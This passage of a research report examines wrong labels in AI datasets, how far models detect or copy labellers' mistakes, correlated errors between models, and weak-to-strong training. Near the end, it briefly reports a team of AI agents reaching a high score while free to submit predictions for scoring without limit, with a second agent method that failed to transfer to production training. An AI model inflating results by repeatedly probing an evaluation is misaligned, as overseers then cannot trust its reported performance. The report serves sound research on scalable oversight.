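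Open-ended answers written by models may have even higher error rates. For *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a model checked 40 synthetic training answers against outside sources and found at least one clearly false claim in 11 of them (27.5%). The count rose to 16 when it included less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body. The sample is tiny, and no person confirmed the model's verdicts. The figure also counts whole answers, so the share of individual claims that are false must be much lower.

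Replacing human labels with model answers doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the NuminaMath answers as unreliable, uses a scoring model to choose new ones, and keeps 452,000 of 860,000 problems. It reports that this method is only about 75% accurate on standard benchmarks.

A wrong label doesn't always produce a wrong reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes training in which a model's most common answer to a question serves as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the label and an attempt are both wrong, they usually differ, so the attempt correctly gets no reward. If the label is wrong, the reward is wrong only when the attempt is right, which is the detectable case, or when it gives the same wrong answer as the label.

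### Whether test-set rates carry over

Error rates measured on test items apply best to training items when both come from the same process, as in SciKnowEval and MedCalc-Bench. Even then, the two rates can diverge after release, because researchers keep correcting popular test sets while old copies of the training data stay in use.

There is less reason to apply one dataset's error rate to an unrelated dataset. The rate from Humanity's Last Exam would be far too high for most training questions, because its filter concentrated wrong labels. Many training questions are also easier, as the 80% match on the first attempt at PhysicsWallah's questions suggests. Experts make fewer mistakes on easy questions, though copying and formatting errors can occur at any difficulty. A model is also more likely to answer easy questions correctly. Training labels may therefore have a lower error rate than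 labels in a hard test set, with a larger share of the errors detectable.

MMLU is a closer match for answer keys copied from exams, but its 1.4% figure comes from questions that students collected by hand. Automated collection adds other faults, such as the scanning errors in NuminaMath. These can spread widely because many datasets reuse the same material. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million reinforcement-learning items and attributed more than 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. It also found about 36,000 items that closely matched questions in mathematics benchmarks, so training and test data can contain the same wrong key.

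When developers filter a dataset to keep only questions where a model's usual answer matches the answer key, they remove nearly all the errors that this model could detect. Most of the wrong keys that remain match the model's own wrong answers.

Selecting hard questions raises the share of wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. After their check, Rastogi and colleagues had a model attempt each question four more times and saved the questions where it never matched the key for the last phase of training. If 1% of the keys were still wrong, and the model never matched 80% of the wrong keys and 5% of the correct ones, 14% of the keys in the last phase would be wrong.

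## How the detectable share changes as models outgrow their labellers

When a model improves and the labels stay the same, the share of items with detectable label errors, *d*, grows only slightly, because it can't exceed the label error rate. It grows much faster when developers move on to questions that the labellers find harder. The more mistakes the model shares with the labeller, the further *d* falls below the label error rate. Models of similar ability share many mistakes, but a model far ahead of its labeller seems to share few with it.

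### A better model with the same labels

Suppose that 92% of a set of yes/no labels are right, and that the model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. This is what happens as the model improves:

| Model accuracy | Label wrong, model right (*d*) | Label right, model wrong (*f*) | Disagreement rate | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 26% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 44% |
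| 95% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 62% |
| 99% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 90% |

Even the 80% model, which is 12 points less accurate than the labels, gives the right answer on four fifths of the items with wrong labels. Raising its accuracy to 99% adds only 1.5 points to *d*. The confirmation rate rises far more, because the more accurate model contradicts very few correct labels. A reviewer would find a wrong label in about one in four of the 80% model's disputes, compared with nine in ten of the 99% model's.

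An old dataset can therefore seem to get worse as models improve, even though its labels have not changed. Reviewers find more errors because searching for them takes less work, as probably happened with FrontierMath.

Atasoy and colleagues' audit of news summaries fits this pattern, although its counts are small. The confirmation rate was 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for the less accurate GPT-5 Mini, but *d* differed by only two points.

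### Harder questions for the same labellers

If harder questions lower the labellers' accuracy from 92% to 80% while the model's stays at 95%, *d* rises from 7.6% to 19%. If the labellers' accuracy falls to 65%, *d* reaches 33%.

The model would presumably find these questions harder too. But with 80% accuracy and labels that were 65% right, *d* would still be 28%, more than three times the share the 99% model could detect in the easier set. The confirmation rate would be lower, at 68% compared with 90% for the 99% model, although many more errors would be detectable.

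Developers have little choice but to move to harder questions, because a question that every model answers correctly is no use for ranking models and little use for training them. Harder questions take more knowledge and time to label. Ansari and colleagues suggest that errors like those in their six physics benchmarks may be difficult to eliminate as developers build benchmarks at larger scale.

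Better labellers can offset the difficulty of the questions. If non-experts labelled GPQA, *d* would be at least 61% for a strong current model, compared with at most 3.7% for the specialists' key to the Diamond subset.

### Which cases can be compared

The table below collects the main cases from the earlier sections. Two of its confirmation rates are new calculations. *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a Stanford AIMS Lab data page covering 71 models, shows that GPT-4o contradicts MMLU's key on 15% of questions. Since *d* was between 1.0% and 1.3%, only about 7% to 9% of those disputes revealed an error in the key. The rate for GPQA's non-experts is calculated from the limits on *d*.

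| Labels | Model | Sample | Label error rate | *d* | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, copied by students | GPT-4o | Random questions from every subject | 1.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% | 7% to 9% |
| Consistency datasets, mostly trained annotators | GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 160 items from each of four datasets | At least 6% to 21% | 6% to 21% | 28% to 62% |
| HaluEval, from how its creators built the answers | GPT-6 Astra | 240 answers | At least 12% | About 12% | About 90% |
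| MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 and a program | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole test set, but physicians checked only 50 disputes | About 17% | About 16% | 74% of the 50 |
| GPQA, non-experts' answers | Any model that is 95% right | Questions written to defeat non-experts | 66% | 61% to 66% | At least 92% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, contributors | GPT-5.2 | Text-only questions that earlier models failed | 15% to 26%, including some flawed questions | About 10% | About 15% |
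| HLE-Physics, contributors | GPT-5.6-Sol | Questions that the model missed in up to five attempts | Unknown | At most 43% | At most 91% |
| ChatGPT answers rated "flawless" | CriticGPT | Answers that CriticGPT flagged | Unknown | Unknown | 24% |

The consistency datasets and HaluEval are reasonably comparable, because both involve checking a text against evidence and the reviewers judged disputes without seeing the labels or the models' answers. The confirmation rate was much higher for GPT-6 than for the 2023 models, while *d* stayed within the earlier range, as expected from the first table. However, the labels had different origins, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference in confirmation rate.

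GPT-5.2's 15% on Humanity's Last Exam isn't comparable with GPT-5.6-Sol's 91% on the exam's physics questions, mainly because the 91% also includes flawed questions. CriticGPT's 24% isn't comparable with any value of *d*, because it covers only flagged answers.

MMLU and the consistency datasets cover different subjects and had different labellers, so comparing them reveals little about the models. But MMLU shows that a model can detect nearly all the wrong labels even when few of its disagreements with the labels are confirmed as label errors. GPT-4o was probably right on most of the questions with wrong keys, but fewer than one in ten of its disagreements with the key revealed a wrong key.

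### Mistakes that labeller and model share

The calculations above assumed independent mistakes. If the label error rate is *l*, the model's error rate is *m*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then both are wrong on this share of items:

*b* = *lm* + *r*√(*l*(1 − *l*)*m*(1 − *m*)).

Since *d* = *l* − *b*, every shared mistake reduces *d*. With labels that are 92% right and a model that is 95% right, *d* is 7.6% if *r* is zero and 5.1% if *r* is 0.42. *d* can't fall below 3%, the difference between the two accuracies.

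In this example, the confirmation rate instead rises from 62% to 71%, because shared mistakes remove equal amounts from *d* and *f*, and *f* is the smaller of the two. A model that repeats many of the labeller's mistakes can therefore look like a very good error detector.

Most measurements of this correlation come from pairs of language models. In addition to their 71 models on MMLU, Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of the 349 were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In both datasets, this agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers.

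Some of that trend could come from wrong labels. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. Suppose two models both contradict MMLU's key on 8% of the questions, and on 1.2% they are both right and the key is wrong. Then 15% of their apparent shared mistakes are shared correct answers. The proportion would be smaller for weak models, which make more real mistakes and give the right answer less often when the key is wrong. In the data from Stanford AIMS Lab, one question about election law has a success rate of 0%. The key is D, and five of the six models whose answers the page displays chose B. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

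The capability gap matters more for *d* than how capable either model is alone. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, six leading models averaged 89% accuracy and five small open models averaged 66%. These were the average correlations between their errors:

| Pair of models | Error correlation |
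|---|---|
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Two small open models | 0.20 |
| One leading and one small model | 0.07 |

If the small models supplied the labels, *d* for a leading model would be 30%, assuming independence. With a correlation of 0.07 it is 29%, so the assumption hardly matters here. It matters more on a second dataset, about safety, where the leading models were only three points more accurate than the small ones. The correlation there was 0.17, which lowers *d* from 24% to 20%. These labels are judgements about which response is better, so the figures may differ for factual labels.

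Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the overlap between the leading models. At least five of the six contradicted the label on 14 of the 400 pairs, but the small models mostly matched it on those pairs. If those labels were wrong, the small models, with 66% accuracy, should mostly have contradicted them too.

Whether models' mistakes become more correlated as capability grows depends on which models are compared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If a developer upgrades the labelling model along with the model being trained, the two will therefore probably still share many mistakes. They should share fewer if the labeller stays the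 same while the trained model surpasses it.

People's mistakes seem to be more varied than models'. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Answers were marked against the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. This suggests that a vote among several people removes more errors than a vote among several models. But the majority of 100 people can also be wrong, so the models may have been right on some of the 51 pairs.

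### Common misconceptions

People and models can also make the same mistake because they learned from the same sources. Suppose that 8% of labels are wrong and a quarter of these repeat a misconception that the model shares. Then *d* can't exceed 6% until the model learns to prefer better sources, however well it reasons about everything else.

Models can easily detect some popular misconceptions. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 myths such as "We only use 10% of our brains." The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, while two groups of people in an earlier study accepted 51% and 63%. If the people's answers were the labels, *d* would be at least 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 8%.

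That figure may overstate the models' knowledge, since every statement is labelled false and a model can do well by tending to reject claims. Some of the "myths" are also open to dispute, including the claim that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups. The models' knowledge wasn't always robust. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied machine-written passages defending the myths, Gemini accepted 51% of them, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

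*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite pattern for beliefs about autism. Models answered 44.8% of the items incorrectly on average, and people 36.2%. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have helped them. With people's answers as the labels, *d* would still be 20% if models and people made mistakes independently, but much lower if their mistakes came from the same popular beliefs, and the averages are consistent with either.

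### When a weak model labels data for a stronger one

The experiments so far compare answers. Training also raises the question of whether a model that could detect a wrong label will keep its own answer or learn to copy the labeller.

Burns and colleagues set up the standard experiment in 2023, in which a larger model, the student, trains on a small model's labels. Their main measure compares the student with a copy of the larger model trained on true labels:

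performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (truth-trained model − weak labeller),

where each term is a model's accuracy. Plain training recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but only about 10% when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred.

The students did copy mistakes. They usually agreed with the weak labeller more often than the labeller was right. On a yes/no task, this means they made more errors by repeating wrong labels than by contradicting correct ones. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to imitate, and the extra training term that rewards confident predictions reduced copying further.

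*Great Models Think Alike* measured how often students corrected such mistakes across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the same language tasks. The weak labellers averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students trained on their labels 82.5%, and the truth-trained models 86.3%. On new test items where the weak labeller was wrong and the truth-trained model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. They repeated the labeller's mistake on the other 28.1%, since these are yes/no tasks. Where the weak labeller was right and the truth-trained model was wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, so they also learned some things from the labeller that the truth-trained model had missed.

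The same results can be used to test directly whether the weak labeller's errors are independent of the truth-trained model's. The paper reports a combined ceiling of 89.2% for the two. If this is the share of items that at least one of them got right, then *d* was 89.2 − 79.2 = 10% of items, compared with the 18% expected if their errors were independent. The student was right on about 7 of those 10 percentage points and repeated the labeller's mistake on the other 3.

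This implies an error correlation of about 0.57, far above the 0.07 between leading and small models in Hossain and colleagues' study. The accuracy gap here was 7 points, compared with 23 in that study, and both models had trained on the same tasks. The 0.57 is probably too high, because it pools tasks of different difficulty and because wrong labels in the test data count as mistakes by both models. Still, a model modestly more accurate than the labeller seems to miss about half of the labeller's mistakes.

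Students also gained less from training when their mistakes overlapped more with the labeller's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

How much a student improves on its labels depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues gave a student weak labels that it could imitate perfectly, and it did little better than the labeller. When they replaced the mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a student inherits only the mistakes it can represent and filters out the rest. A less accurate labeller can therefore be better to learn from if the student filters out more of its mistakes.

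Another way to prevent copying is to discard doubtful labels before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The network learned from MMLU questions with known answers, and the researchers then applied it to five other question sets, mostly about science. These are average accuracies for two of their students:

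| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeller | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

About 98% of the labels that the filter selected from the Qwen labeller were right, which left few mistakes to copy. The filter did worse on harder material. On a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, only 69% of the selected answers were right.

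The table also shows that a high share of the gap recovered, the usual measure, doesn't necessarily mean that a student learned to overcome wrong labels. Under Burns and colleagues' formula, OLMo2-13B would have recovered 81% of the gap before any training, because it was already far more accurate than its labeller. Training on unfiltered weak labels would raise that to only 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student, and by that standard the unfiltered labels gave 12% of the benefit of true labels.

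Correction methods can also fail outside the setting they were developed in. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested methods for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning methods by hand, and their best recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents found a method that recovered 97%, although the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Another of the agents' methods recovered 78%. It corrects each label by combining an estimate of how error-prone the weak labeller is on that item with the strong model's own prediction. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

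Human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from so much human text that a future model could become very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Their student models had no comparable training in imitating small models. The 28% copying rate could therefore be too low for human labels, especially where people's mistakes follow a pattern, such as overlooking false claims in confident prose.
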